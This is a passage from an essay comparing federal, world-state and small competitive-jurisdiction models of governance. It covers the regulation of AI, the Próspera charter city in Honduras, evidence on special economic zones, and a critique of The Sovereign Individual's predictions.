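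Ulaş (2016), in *Doing things by halves*, replies that Pogge has not found a third option between a world state and sovereign states. If a constitution gives each level powers that no other level can revoke, the system is a federal world state. If members can leave and take back their powers, as in the European Union, they are still sovereign. Ulaş also thinks the second arrangement needs more goodwill than a world state would, because even people who feel strong loyalty to one another need laws to make them pay taxes. In 1970 the richer members of the United Nations pledged to give 0.7 percent of their yearly output in aid, but very few have ever done so.

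Ulaş is right about the classification, but the division of powers still matters. People who fear a world government that decides everything might accept one that could only inspect weapons factories, provided its powers really were limited to that.

In *Bounding Power*, Daniel Deudney hopes to avoid a world sovereign. He believes that security requires avoiding both anarchy, in which nobody can restrain states, and hierarchy, in which nobody can restrain the ruler. States would give up the freedom to arm as they liked and would bind one another through inspections and shared institutions, none of which would stand above everyone else. Campbell Craig, in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, identifies two arguments behind this proposal. The first is that a world state strong enough to prevent war would also be strong enough to kill its own citizens. The second is that a union of the whole planet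 would have no foreign enemies to fight, so it wouldn't need to be built like an ordinary state.

Craig doubts that such a system could remain free of hierarchy. Nuclear weapons are small and easy to hide, so inspectors would need a great deal of power to find them and to deal with a government that cheated. He also expects the United States to dominate any such system in practice, which Russia and China would not accept.

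Deudney's historical model is the early United States. The country relied largely on state militias until the mid-nineteenth century, so a union can survive for decades without a central monopoly of force. But as Filippov and colleagues note, it took a civil war to establish that federal law was supreme over state law. Nuclear-armed members could not safely settle that question by war.

### Three powers over AI

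Under the spillover test, a power belongs to the smallest jurisdiction that contains nearly everyone its use affects. The easiest case is a city whose police use facial recognition only on its own streets, because residents get most of the extra safety and suffer most of the loss of privacy. Another city might reasonably weigh safety and privacy differently. Oates's conditions roughly hold here, so each city should decide for itself.

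If a city shares its images with other police forces, a false match could lead to an arrest hundreds of miles away, so a higher level of government should regulate the sharing. A local majority might also use the cameras to harass a minority. Because the victims live in the city, this harm is not a spillover, and the test would leave their protection to the majority. Federalists therefore need Madison's argument as well as Oates's to justify a national guarantee of the minority's rights.

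Rules for hiring software are harder to assign to one level of government. Most applicants a program screens may live near the employer, and places differ on how to weigh fairness, privacy and the employer's freedom to choose, which favours local rules. But a company that sells the same program everywhere would have to adapt it to each set of rules, so a single standard saves money. Remote work also spreads the effects across borders. The test gives no clear answer here, because the result depends on whether those savings and spillovers are larger than the loss from uniformity, and their sizes have to be estimated separately.

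A common minimum with local additions is the obvious compromise. It would protect applicants everywhere but give up some of the savings from a single standard. That loss would be smaller if AI made it cheap to adapt software to local rules. Supporters of a central standard also worry that local governments would weaken their rules to attract employers. Oates reviews a similar worry about American environmental policy in the 1980s, when the federal government handed some responsibilities to the states. None of the studies he knew of found that states had cut spending on pollution control or let the environment deteriorate. But employers may be easier to move than factories, so this evidence only suggests what would happen with hiring software.

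Under this test, the top level should regulate the training of the most capable models if a failure could harm people everywhere, because no city or country contains everyone at risk. But only the dangerous part of the activity belongs there. A data centre's noise and water use are mainly local matters, and a country can decide how to tax its profits. A world body might therefore need the power to inspect large training runs and stop dangerous ones, but no general power over AI.

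Even this answer depends on how dangerous a training run is, which is disputed. Someone who thinks one could kill millions of foreigners sees an enormous spillover, while someone who thinks the danger is slight sees a national industry that foreigners want to restrain. Both can use the test to work out what follows from their view, but it can't settle which of them is right. American and European governments are already arguing over similar questions about who should regulate AI.

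### Whether the division would last

Even a good division of powers may not survive, because central governments tend to grow. According to Filippov and colleagues, the American federal government raised about 60 cents in 1902 for every dollar that states and localities raised. A century later, it raised about as much as they did. Giving local governments control over the division wouldn't necessarily stop this, according to von Hagen, because local politicians may hand powers to the centre in exchange for permission to protect local monopolies, or to avoid answering to their own voters. He concludes that citizens need a veto over such transfers and the right to challenge them in court.

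The growth of the centre is not inevitable. Filippov and colleagues report that between 1975 and 1997, the share of total government revenue going to governments below the national level rose from 24 to 33 percent in Australia, from 48 to 52 percent in Canada and from 5 to 19 percent in Spain. It fell from 37 to 33 percent in Germany and from 48 to 43 percent in Switzerland. Revenue is an imperfect measure of power, since a central government can tell local ones how to spend their money, but these figures don't fit a general law of centralisation. Filippov and colleagues think written limits work only when politicians benefit from respecting them, so they focus heavily on elections and party systems.

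William Riker, one of the most influential theorists of federalism, argued that federations begin as bargains among leaders with military and expansionist aims (summarised in Volden 2004, *Origin, Operation, and Significance*). The leaders want a larger territory without conquering it, usually because they face an outside threat or hope to threaten somebody else. A federation of the whole world would have no outsiders, so Riker's theory fits a coalition of democracies that fears its rivals much better than it fits a union that includes those rivals.

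One reply is that a dangerous technology could take the place of a foreign enemy, but the closest historical test is discouraging. In early 1946, a few months after Hiroshima, an American government report proposed giving an international agency control of atomic materials and facilities. By Craig's account, American leaders feared that the Soviet Union would secretly build a bomb after the United States had given up its own. A revised American plan let the United States keep its bombs until inspections were in place, and Stalin would not consider it. Each government feared the other more than the weapon. Many scholars reject Riker's stronger claim that every federation requires a military threat, so a world federation isn't impossible, but its supporters still have to explain why rivals would trust it before it exists.

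Emergencies involving AI might also move too fast for a federation. If a dangerous system could spread across the world in minutes, a dozen governments would have no time to consult. Federalists reply that local action can be faster, since the operator of a data centre can disconnect it sooner than a distant capital can. Governments can agree in advance on when operators must do so. A central authority is needed when many places have to act at once, but member governments could give it only the power to order such action and make every order expire within days unless they renewed it.

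This works only if the members can tell whether the centre is abusing its power. Rost warns that emergency powers tend to expand, and that people must be able to override an AI authority using only the abilities they have. He also finds that normally independent checks begin to fail together when the authority is far more capable than the people it governs, because they all rely on people's ability to understand what it is doing. If every member relied on the centre's own AI to explain an emergency, a dozen vetoes might offer no more protection than one. The members would need separate means of checking the explanation, including AI systems that the centre didn't control.

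## The case for many small jurisdictions that people can leave

Supporters of many small jurisdictions want to check bad government by letting people leave, whereas federalists expect one level of government to restrain another. Someone whose town or city-state governs badly could take their work and taxes elsewhere without first winning an election or a court case. Economists and philosophers developed most of this argument between 1956 and 1980. Investors and activists have been trying to build places that work this way since about 2008, but the results so far are considerably weaker than the theory.

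### Choosing a government by moving

The economist Charles Tiebout set out the basic model in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956). Paul Samuelson had pointed out that governments cannot easily learn how much people value public services, because people have a reason to understate that value if they expect to be taxed according to their answer. Tiebout replied that people reveal what they want from local services when they choose where to live.

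Suppose that in each of Oates's two towns, half the residents want a lot of mosquito spraying and half want little. Both towns would settle on 6 units, for a total net benefit of 36. Now suppose the residents move so that those who want little spraying live in one town and those who want a lot live in the other. The first town would buy 4 units and the second 8, and the total net benefit would rise to 40. This sorting doesn't require any official to find out what residents want.

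Tiebout listed the assumptions this requires. People must be able to move freely, know what each town offers and have many towns to choose from. A town's services must not affect people elsewhere. Each town has a best size, and towns below it try to attract residents. He also assumed that no job ties anyone to a place, and suggested imagining that everybody lives on dividends. That was far-fetched in 1956, but it would become more realistic if AI did most of the work and people lived on investments. However, a government that no longer needs people's labour may not mind losing them. People who lived on payments from their own government, by contrast, could lose their whole income by leaving.

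Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan applied the same mechanism to taxation. In *The Power to Tax* (1980), they imagine a government that raises as much revenue as it can, and doubt that elections alone will stop it. Suppose a household's services cost $8,000 a year, a neighbouring town charges exactly that, and moving would cost the household the equivalent of $2,000 a year. The government can then charge the household at most $10,000 a year. If moving cost $20,000 a year, the limit would be $28,000. The limit depends on the total cost of the household's cheapest alternative, and it doesn't protect land, which cannot move.

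Brennan and Buchanan therefore wanted taxing powers to stay with small jurisdictions. They warned that governments would try to escape the competition by letting a central authority collect taxes for all of them and share out the money, much as firms form a cartel. Oates tested the theory in *Searching for Leviathan* (1985), comparing 43 countries and the American states, and found no strong tendency for decentralised governments to be smaller. The theory also has the unwelcome implication that a town that taxes the rich to support the poor will tend to attract the poor and lose the rich, even if most of its residents want the policy.

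### Communities that anyone may leave

Robert Nozick's argument rests more on how much people differ than on efficiency. In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he argues that no single society could be best for everybody, and proposes a framework in which people can found whatever community they like and try to persuade others to join. A community could abolish private property or require daily prayer, as long as it let its members leave. Communities that nobody wanted to live in would empty. Nozick thought people would find good ways of living far more reliably by trying out different communities than a planner could by designing them.

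Nozick's framework needs a minimal state above the communities to stop them from attacking one another and from holding members against their will. He admits that children are a hard case, because they need to learn that other ways of life exist before they can choose one. The minimal state makes his utopia compatible with Bostrom's idea of a singleton that enforces a few background rules. The two camps would disagree mainly about whether an authority strong enough to guarantee that people can leave would limit itself to that role.

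The right to leave one jurisdiction also doesn't give people a right to enter another. Nozick's communities may refuse applicants, and Tiebout's towns stop recruiting once they reach their best size. People gain very little from the framework if no attractive community will admit them, and this problem affects poor people most.

### Hirschman's warning

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between leaving a failing organisation (exit) and staying to try to change it (voice). Economists tended to trust exit and political scientists voice, and Hirschman wanted to know how the two interact.

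Hirschman started by asking why Nigeria's railways stayed bad when strong competition from lorries should have forced them to improve. The railways could count on public money, so losing customers did not hurt them much, and the customers who switched to lorries were the ones who would have complained most loudly. Their exit removed the pressure of complaints, which Hirschman called voice, without adding any other pressure to improve. He feared the same would happen to state schools if the parents who care most about quality move their children to private ones.

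The possibility of leaving can make a government worse for those who remain. In Hirschman's account, loyalty helps because it keeps some dissatisfied people in place long enough to fight for improvements, and their threat to leave makes others listen. He later decided that leaving and speaking out could also reinforce each other. In East Germany in 1989, thousands of citizens fled to the West, which encouraged others to protest at home, and the regime fell. Leaving probably disciplines a government best when the government needs the people who go and those who stay can still organise.

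### How the new jurisdictions would work

The most common kind is the special economic zone, an area where a state relaxes some of its rules, usually on customs, taxes and business permits. National courts and criminal law normally still apply. Governments set up these zones to attract investment, and most are not meant to govern people's lives.

A charter city is a new city that a state allows to have its own laws and administration. The economist Paul Romer began promoting the idea in 2009, using Hong Kong as his model. In his plan, one country would supply empty land, and a second, with a reputation for good government, would guarantee the rules. People from anywhere could decide whether to come. Romer hoped this would let poor people live under better institutions without emigrating to a rich country. The Charter Cities Institute, an American non-profit, now promotes a version in which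 host governments work with private developers and no foreign state is involved.

Seasteads are floating settlements in the open ocean, meant to be beyond the control of existing governments. Patri Friedman, David Friedman's son, founded the Seasteading Institute with Wayne Gramlich in 2008, with money from the investor Peter Thiel. If homes stood on separate platforms, a dissatisfied household could detach its own and move to another settlement. In Brennan and Buchanan's terms, this would bring the cost of moving towards zero. But the law of the sea gives coastal states authority over artificial islands up to 200 nautical miles from shore, and calm, shallow water is mostly closer than that. French Polynesia signed a preliminary agreement with the Institute in 2017 and dropped it after local opposition. In 2019 the Thai navy towed away a couple's floating cabin off Phuket.

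In *The Network State* (2022), the technology investor Balaji Srinivasan proposes that an online community form around a shared moral purpose, build trust and a common budget, and then buy property in many places. The community would publish verified figures for its population, income and land. Once it was as large as a small country, it would seek diplomatic recognition from an existing state. Its members would be scattered across jurisdictions governed by others, which raises the separate question of whether laws can apply to people based on their membership in a community instead of where they are.

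AI could help all of these projects by lowering k, the fixed cost of government in the line model. If that cost is $50 million a year, it comes to $5,000 per person in a jurisdiction of 10,000 residents and $50 per person in one of a million. A 90 percent cut would save $4,500 per person in the smaller jurisdiction and $45 in the larger one. Próspera's *e-Gov Portal* already advertises "Governance as a Service" and presents taxes as a price to keep low. Software would help less with problems that depend on other governments, such as defending territory or getting foreign banks and courts to accept a tiny jurisdiction's documents. Próspera's history suggests that these problems may be more serious.

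### Próspera and Honduras

Próspera, on the Caribbean island of Roatán, is the best-known attempt to build a charter city. Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), an account hostile to the project, begins in 2011, when the Honduran Congress changed the constitution to allow largely self-governing regions on Romer's model. The Supreme Court struck down the scheme in October 2012, after four of the five judges in its constitutional chamber had ruled against it. Congress removed those four judges in December. A month later it passed a new constitutional amendment, much like the first, that created Zones for Employment and Economic Development, or ZEDEs. Romer had already left, complaining that the government had shut out the commission meant to oversee the plan.

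Erick Brimen, the founder of Próspera, describes it in *Honduras Próspera*, a page on his website. A Honduran oversight committee approved it as the first ZEDE in December 2017. It has its own commercial and civil law, adapted from American models, and an arbitration centre that must settle many disputes within sixty days. Regulated businesses can choose to follow Honduran law, the law of any of about thirty rich countries, or a rule written for them. The effective tax rates are 5 percent on personal income and 1 percent on business income, plus 1 percent a year on the value of land.

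Residents have less say than these choices might suggest. They will eventually elect five of the council's nine members, and the promoter appoints the other four. A new rule needs six votes, or two-thirds of the council, so the residents' representatives cannot pass one without at least one of the promoter's. Residents gain power as the population grows, and once it reaches 10,000 they could repeal any rule by direct vote. By Brimen's figures, there were 2,399 residents in March 2026, but only 255 of them physically lived there. The rest held some form of e-residency.

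Many Hondurans regarded the zones as a sale of national territory, and Xiomara Castro won the presidency in late 2021 after promising to abolish them. In April 2022 Congress repealed the ZEDE law and voted to remove the zones from the constitution. The constitutional change needed ratification, and Próspera has told residents and investors in a notice that this may no longer be possible. On 20 September 2024 the Supreme Court ruled the whole legal framework unconstitutional.

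ICSID's *Decision on Preliminary Objections Under Article 10.20.5 of CAFTA-DR* (2025) records that three Próspera companies filed a claim against Honduras in December 2022 at ICSID, the World Bank's centre for disputes between investors and states. They rely on a trade agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic, and on a 2021 contract in which Honduras promised them legal stability. El Mostrador's *Próspera* (2026) puts the claim at $10.7 billion, roughly a quarter of what Honduras produces in a year. Próspera says it has attracted more than $120 million in American private investment. If that figure is about right, the claim is nearly 90 times as large, so most of it must be for something other than money already spent.

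The tribunal rejected Honduras's first argument, that the companies should have gone to Honduran courts. In January 2026, Honduras asked the tribunal to rule separately on some further objections, including that the case involved the country's essential security and that Próspera had never been lawfully established. The tribunal refused in March, in ICSID's *Procedural Order No 6* (2026), mainly because it could not separate these questions from the rest of the dispute. The full case is therefore going ahead, and the tribunal has not yet decided whether Honduras has to pay.

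Nasry Asfura, a conservative elected in late 2025, has been friendlier to the investors. On 17 July 2026, the economic development minister signed an agreement that recognises Próspera as a partner in dealing with international investors, according to *Próspera*, an editorial for the Honduran station Radio Progreso (Pineda, 2026). On the same day, the foreign ministry announced that Honduras had ratified its return to ICSID, which it had left under Castro (ABC Color, *Honduras formaliza su regreso a organismo de arbitraje de inversiones*, 2026). Its membership took effect on 16 August (Mason, *Honduras Returns to the World Bank's Arbitration Court*, 2026).

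None of this has restored the zone's legal basis. Cruz (2026), in *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026*, tells investors that the special zones "remain legally void". Próspera still operates. In July it signed a biotechnology partnership with a subsidiary of the German company Merck KGaA, according to La Prensa's *Próspera firma alianza con empresa alemana y anuncia proyectos de innovación* (2026). On 15 September it appointed a "civil prosecutor". The state attorney, Dagoberto Aspra, had been considering talks with the company, according to Lopez (2026), in *PGR no descarta acudir a tribunales por nombramiento de fiscal en ZEDE*. Instead he filed a criminal complaint accusing the new prosecutor and Próspera's chief administrator, Jorge Colindres, of treason and usurping public functions.

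Aspra reasons that the 2024 ruling voided the framework from the beginning, so no appointment under it can be valid (Quintero, 2026, *PGR interpone denuncia penal contra ejecutivos de ZEDE Próspera*). Colindres is also the official who had signed July's agreement with the minister. Próspera responded by proposing talks with the state attorney and other institutions (El Heraldo, 2026, *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR*). A week later, Flores complained in a second Radio Progreso editorial, *Próspera* (2026), that the presidency, Congress, the courts and the public prosecutors had done nothing.

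Both sides have a reasonable complaint. Investors who built under a law and a signed contract lost their legal basis within a few years. But the law came from a Congress that had just dismissed the judges who stood in its way. Brimen points out that the Supreme Court later upheld the ZEDE law unanimously, but this is much less reassuring because the previous judges had been dismissed. His page also leaves out the 2024 ruling. A promise made in this way was likely to look illegitimate to the next government, however carefully it was drafted.

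### What special economic zones have achieved

Próspera is a single, unusual case. Ordinary special economic zones provide far more evidence. The United Nations trade body UNCTAD counted nearly 5,400 of them in 147 economies in its *World Investment Report 2019*. Promoters of new cities usually cite Shenzhen, which has grown from a few hundred thousand people to over 17 million since China opened it to foreign investment in 1980.

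Jin Wang's *The Economic Impact of Special Economic Zones* (2013) compares Chinese municipalities that received zones early with those that received them later, to test whether the zones caused growth or were placed where growth would have happened anyway. A zone raised foreign investment per person by about 22 percent. Wages rose by about 8 percent and living costs by about 5 percent, so real wages rose. Later zones brought smaller benefits and did more to draw firms away from other places, which suggests that the first zones benefited partly from being scarce.

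Results elsewhere are much less impressive. *Toward Economically Dynamic Special Economic Zones in Emerging Countries* (2019), by Susanne Frick, Andrés Rodríguez-Pose and Michael Wong, uses night-time brightness in satellite images to measure the growth of 346 zones in 22 emerging economies. It finds that growth is hard to sustain after an early burst. Large zones near big cities and markets tended to do better, while generous tax breaks made little consistent difference. In a companion study, Frick and Rodríguez-Pose found that zones did help surrounding areas, but the benefit faded quickly with distance. Meir Alkon (2018) found no sign of wider development around India's zones.

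These studies count against the idea that better rules can make a city grow almost anywhere, but they don't test it directly, because few of the zones had their own courts or a different system of law. Shenzhen doesn't test it either, because it had an exceptional location next to Hong Kong, and a powerful national government chose it, protected it and could have closed it. It is a good example of a decentralised experiment inside a large state, so federalists could cite it as easily as supporters of small jurisdictions.

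### Freedom cities and network-state settlements

Some of Próspera's backers have turned to the United States, where a promise from the government might be more reliable. In March 2023, Donald Trump proposed a contest to charter up to ten "freedom cities" on federal land. Wired reported in March 2025 that a group called the Freedom Cities Coalition, which included Próspera's chief of staff Trey Goff, was meeting officials and drafting legislation. The coalition wanted places where companies could run drug trials or build nuclear reactors without the usual federal approvals. No city was under construction at that point.

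An American freedom city would still be subject to the Constitution and to Congress, which could reverse its decision. The proposed exemptions also show how closely a useful experiment can resemble a regulatory haven, a place that attracts activity by permitting what others forbid. A drug trial mostly endangers volunteers who have agreed to it, but a reactor accident could harm people outside the city who never agreed to the risk.

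Network-state settlements have so far been closer to campuses than to countries. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gathered about 200 people in Montenegro for two months in 2023 under the name Zuzalu. Srinivasan opened the Network School in 2024 at Forest City, a largely empty development in Malaysia near Singapore, where members live under Malaysian law and pay monthly for a room, meals and classes. Another group, Praxis, announced $525 million of financing in 2024 for a future city but had no territory. Zuzalu and the Network School show that online communities can get people to live together, but recognition as a state would also require an existing government to see some advantage in granting it.

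### Dependence on host states

Critics object that none of these places is fully independent. A charter city depends on the tolerance of its host state, whose voters can elect a government that opposes it. Promoters reply mainly that treaties and arbitration make it expensive for the host to break its promises. Brimen lists three protections for Próspera: a two-thirds requirement for amending the ZEDE law, Honduras's treaty obligations to investors, and enforcement through ICSID. The first failed within five years of Próspera's approval, when Congress voted unanimously for repeal. The other two may still produce an enormous award. They haven't stopped Honduran courts from declaring the zone void, but the arbitration claim gives any Honduran government a strong reason to negotiate, and Asfura's agreement in July may be partly a response to that pressure.

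This protection also comes from a higher authority. Próspera depends on treaties between states and a tribunal with authority over a national government, as small states do in the theory of Gancia and colleagues. Supporters can fairly answer that Luxembourg and Singapore depend on larger institutions too. But if so, small jurisdictions still need some higher authority to enforce the rules that keep them in existence, as they do in Nozick's framework.

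### Leaving the poor behind

The other common criticism is that people who can afford to choose their government will do so, leaving everyone else with a poorer one. Pineda contrasts the privileges of a few very rich investors with the millions of Hondurans still waiting for hospitals, schools and drinking water. The zone's neighbours have more specific complaints. Inside Climate News' *In Honduras, Libertarians and Legal Claims Threaten to Bankrupt a Nation* reports that people in Crawfish Rock, a fishing village of a few hundred beside Próspera, at first thought the development was just another hotel. A villager quoted in *Crypto Bros Are Trying to Bankrupt Honduras for Scuttling Their Private Cities*, published by Foreign Policy in Focus, describes constant stress and divided families. Criterio.hn's *ZEDE Próspera* reports that the owners of the neighbouring resort built a wall across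 a beach that is public under Honduran law.

Exit does not help these people, because they never joined Próspera and moving away would mean giving up the village they want to protect. Their losses are spillovers, which Tiebout assumed did not exist. Similar disputes are likely wherever promoters look for cheap land that seems empty. In July 2026, indigenous leaders in the Honduran region of La Mosquitia said that nobody had consulted them about a planned "Ciudad Blanca Tech Park", according to Política Argentina's *Ciudad "autónoma" en Honduras* (2026).

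Próspera replies that it brings work and investment to the island, and has published more than 70 testimonials from Hondurans who say they have benefited. Romer's original answer is better. Poor people already try to leave badly governed places, often at great risk, and rich countries turn most of them away. A new city in their own country that admitted anyone willing to follow its rules would give them a choice they lack. A country might also copy a successful city's rules, as China did after Shenzhen.

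That answer depends on building cities large enough to matter and open to people with little money. Próspera has hardly begun to test this, with 255 physical residents in a country of over 10 million. Its investors may not mainly want growth, either. Thibault Serlet, a researcher at a consultancy on special zones, writes that the investors don't seriously expect to make money and hope to see similar experiments in their own countries. His article, *A Crypto Libertarian Paradise Just Lost An Existential Battle With Honduras*, was reposted by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Such investors could regard Próspera as a success even if it stayed too small to help Hondurans looking for a better place to live.

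## The claim that technology frees individuals from the territorial state

Charter cities and seasteads need somewhere to build, so they depend on states that already control the land or the nearby water. In *The Sovereign Individual* (1997), the American investment writer James Dale Davidson and William Rees-Mogg, a former editor of The Times of London, argued that successful people would soon escape this dependence, because their money could leave a state even if they stayed. They expected computers to destroy the nation state within a lifetime. The economist Glen Weyl, in *Sovereign Nonsense* (2022), describes the book as rarely read in intellectual circles but exceptionally influential in the technology industry. Srinivasan's network state develops the same idea.

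### Governments as sellers of protection

Davidson and Rees-Mogg call their method "megapolitics". They think that ideals and elections have little effect on which kinds of government survive. Survival depends instead on how much it costs to use violence or defend against it, and on how profitable violence is. Terrain, climate, disease and technology all change these costs. As an illustration, they write that lions would starve if lambs grew wings. Large states win when force is most profitable on a large scale, as they think it was after gunpowder spread, and fall apart when it stops being profitable.

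Davidson and Rees-Mogg borrow much of this from the historian Frederic Lane, who treated governments as businesses that sell protection. Part of a tax pays for that protection, and Lane was tempted to call the rest plunder. He divided the last thousand years of Western history into four stages. In the first, armed bands fought one another and looted. In the second, local lords won monopolies of force and took most of what people produced above subsistence. In the third, merchants kept more of this surplus than rulers did. In the fourth, which Davidson and Rees-Mogg date from about 1750, better technology raised profits more than cheaper protection did, so businesses could thrive under expensive governments.

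Davidson and Rees-Mogg think this explains why taxes rose so high in the twentieth century. Owners could not move a steel mill or a mine, and governments could collect income tax from wages at the factory. They add a fifth stage, in which business moves online. No government has ever had a lasting monopoly of force on the open sea, and they think one is even less likely in cyberspace, which isn't a territory.

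### From hidden wealth to small states

Davidson and Rees-Mogg go on to argue that people would earn more of their income from ideas and information, which they could sell from anywhere. Encryption would hide their payments from tax collectors, and private digital money would let them move their savings instantly. Davidson and Rees-Mogg imagine a bank account based in five jurisdictions at once, which would automatically move the money if one of them tried to seize it. Governments would lose much of their income tax, as well as the revenue they get from inflation, since people could refuse to hold a currency that was losing value. Large states could no longer pay for their promises and would break up into small ones, which would compete for residents much as hotels compete for guests.

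In Brennan and Buchanan's model, the cost of moving sets the limit on taxes. Davidson and Rees-Mogg in effect claim that this cost falls almost to zero for money, even when its owner stays put.

They thought the incentive would be irresistible. The top 1 percent of American taxpayers paid an average of more than $125,000 a year in federal income tax. Investing that amount every year at 10 percent would produce about $55 million after forty years, and they suggested asking people on the streets of New York or Toronto whether they would move to Bermuda for that much. A 10 percent return is generous, but even at 5 percent the total would be about $15 million.

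Governments could try to agree to keep taxes high, but Davidson and Rees-Mogg expected this to fail for the same reason that price-fixing fails in a market with hundreds of sellers. Their example was the Seychelles, which had offered protection from extradition to anyone who invested $10 million.

They conceded that governments could still tax consumption, charge a fixed tax per head, or even hold rich people to ransom. This weakens their argument more than they admit. Someone who hides their income is still physically in some state's territory, and usually has a home and family there. That state can demand a tax return and imprison people who lie on it.

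### The record since 1997

Several of the predictions are specific enough to check:

| Prediction | When | Result by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An untaxed online economy becomes the world's largest | 2010s | Online business is enormous, but governments tax it |
| Paying income tax at 1990s rates becomes a matter of choice | Soon after 2000 | Wrong |
| Governments lose 50 to 70 percent of their taxing capacity | No date | No sign of it |
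| Private digital money ends inflation | No date | Wrong; American inflation passed 9 percent in 2022 |
| A secession referendum dissolves Canada | "Only a matter of time" | Canada is intact |
| Incomes become more unequal within countries and more equal between them | No date | Largely right |
| Software translates conversations as people speak | "In time" | Right |

*The Sovereign Individual* showed a better understanding of the technology than most people had at the time. It predicted that firms would hire bookkeepers in Bangalore over the internet and that software would diagnose illnesses and draft contracts. It also predicted non-government digital money more than a decade before Bitcoin began in 2009. Its forecast about inequality was good too, although much of the convergence between countries came from China, which had a strong state.

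Their political forecasts did much worse. According to the OECD, its members, which are mostly rich countries, collected an average of about 33 percent of GDP in tax in 2000 and 34 percent in 2024. A fall of 50 to 70 percent would have left between 10 and 17 percent. American revenue did fall, from about 28 to 26 percent of GDP, but Congress voted for large tax cuts during those years. A study by Geoffrey Garrett and Deborah Mitchell found that governments had responded to more open markets by spending more on welfare. Davidson and Rees-Mogg mention this study and thought the online economy would reverse the trend, but rich countries now spend a larger share of GDP on social programmes than in 1997.

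The number of states has hardly changed since 1997, when the United Nations had 185 members. It now has 193, and five of the eight newcomers were already independent. The other three are Timor-Leste, Montenegro and South Sudan. Kosovo has also declared independence but is not a member. National identity and war explain these cases much better than taxes do. Belgium and Italy, which the authors named alongside Canada as countries whose debts encouraged separatism, have also stayed together.

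*The Sovereign Individual* predicted that digital money would be anonymous and probably defined in ounces of gold, but it has turned out to be easier to trace than that. Bitcoin records every payment on a public ledger. The ledger doesn't list names, but once investigators connect an address to a person, they can see every payment to and from that address. In 2022 American officials seized about 94,000 stolen bitcoin, then worth $3.6 billion, after following the money through thousands of transfers. Some currencies, such as Monero, hide much more, but many large exchanges refuse to handle them. For ordinary payments people mostly use stablecoins, tokens designed to hold the value of a national currency, nearly always the dollar. The largest issuers can freeze these tokens at a government's request.

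Encryption worked roughly as promised, but its advocates wrongly assumed that hiding messages would be enough to hide wealth. People eventually want to spend their money, and to do so they usually need a bank, an exchange or a seller with an address and a licence that the state can revoke.

Governments used this weakness to build something close to the cartel that Davidson and Rees-Mogg had called all but impossible. Under a law passed in 2010, the United States told foreign banks to report their American customers or lose 30 percent of many of the payments they received from American sources. Over 100 jurisdictions now exchange account information every year under a common OECD standard, and in 2023 they shared data on about 134 million accounts holding about €12 trillion. They include the Seychelles, as well as Bermuda, the Cayman Islands and Uruguay, which Davidson and Rees-Mogg recommended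 as refuges. Exchanges of data on cryptocurrency holdings are due to start in 2027.

The EU Tax Observatory, a research group in Paris, estimates in its *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* that households still keep wealth worth about a tenth of world GDP offshore. But the share of that wealth that escapes tax has fallen from nearly all of it to about a quarter in roughly a decade. Companies still shift large profits to low-tax countries, so the governments' tax cartel is much stronger against individuals than against companies. The cartel has held because a few governments controlled markets that no bank could do without, and they made everyone else's cooperation a condition of access. It therefore didn't need hundreds of equal competitors to agree.

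The rich also move less than the $55 million question suggests. *Millionaire Migration and Taxation of the Elite* (Cristobal Young and colleagues, 2016) used the tax records of Americans who earned at least $1 million a year between 1999 and 2011. It found that about 2.4 percent moved to another state each year, compared with 2.9 percent of the general population. Moving between American states is much easier than moving abroad, and several states have no income tax. Henley & Partners, a firm that sells relocation advice, forecast that 142,000 millionaires would change countries in 2025, well under 1 percent of the world's total.

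Some people do respond strongly to taxes. *Migration and Wage Effects of Taxing Top Earners* (Kleven et al., 2014) found that the number of highly paid foreigners in Denmark roughly doubled after the country offered them a temporary tax break. A few departures could also matter more than they once did, because the top 1 percent of American taxpayers now pay about 40 percent of federal income tax, up from the 28.7 percent that Davidson and Rees-Mogg reported. Still, competition for the rich has not stopped states from taxing them.

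### Thiel's contrast between AI and cryptocurrency

Peter Thiel, the investor who helped fund the Seasteading Institute, wrote a preface for the 2020 edition of Davidson and Rees-Mogg's *The Sovereign Individual*. He thinks technology pulls politics in two directions. AI might let a government control a whole economy from the centre, which Thiel says is why the Chinese Communist Party likes it so much. Strong cryptography might let individuals run their own affairs. "If AI is communist, crypto is libertarian," he writes, and he expects the future to lie somewhere between the two.

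Thiel admits that Davidson and Rees-Mogg missed the rise of China. They had treated Hong Kong as a model for the small jurisdictions of the future, and Beijing has since crushed its autonomy. He still thinks China raises the stakes of their argument more than it refutes it. This is too kind to the book, because China has contradicted its central claim that no government could control cyberspace. In their example of a translated call to a factory foreman in Shanghai, Davidson and Rees-Mogg say it will hardly matter whether the Chinese government wants the call to take place. China now blocks much of the foreign internet and makes its citizens register for online services under their real names.

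The contrast between the two technologies is also overstated. Bitcoin's public ledger is useful to the police, and stablecoins have spread the currency of the world's most powerful government. AI can also be decentralised. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful reasoning model that anyone could download and run on their own machines, which counts against the claim that AI is naturally communist. But training the largest models takes enormous computing power, so AI may still favour central control during development.

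In a talk transcribed in Mind Matters' *Peter Thiel at COSM* (2021), Thiel recalls that in 1969 people expected computers to put a few large companies and governments in control of everything, but by 1999 they expected radical decentralisation. Davidson and Rees-Mogg wrote when this later expectation was near its peak.

### Hammond's private platforms

The economist Samuel Hammond offers a version of the thesis that doesn't depend on people hiding money. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), he argues that institutions depend on the costs of finding information, striking bargains and checking that people keep them. AI could change these costs faster than governments can reform. If so, people will turn to private services that work better, and the state will either fragment or retreat to a few basic functions.

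Hammond's main example is the taxi. City governments used to license drivers because passengers had no other way to judge them. Uber and Lyft replaced much of that licensing with ratings, tracking and automatic pricing, and taxis' share of trips in New York fell from about 90 percent to about 10 percent in five years. Hammond expects the same to happen to courts, schools, product safety and policing. In his view, private AI arbitrators would settle disputes in an afternoon while public courts were overwhelmed by lawsuits written by AI.

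He illustrates this with a timeline that assumes the American government changes little. By the early 2030s tax revenue is falling, because income has shifted from workers to owners of capital and AI accountants have made tax affairs too complicated to audit. After 2040, cities become company towns with checkpoints and private networks. Some countries become police states or Gulf-style monarchies, and a few remain open societies with very capable digital governments, like Estonia's. Others collapse, and strong states conquer failed neighbours.

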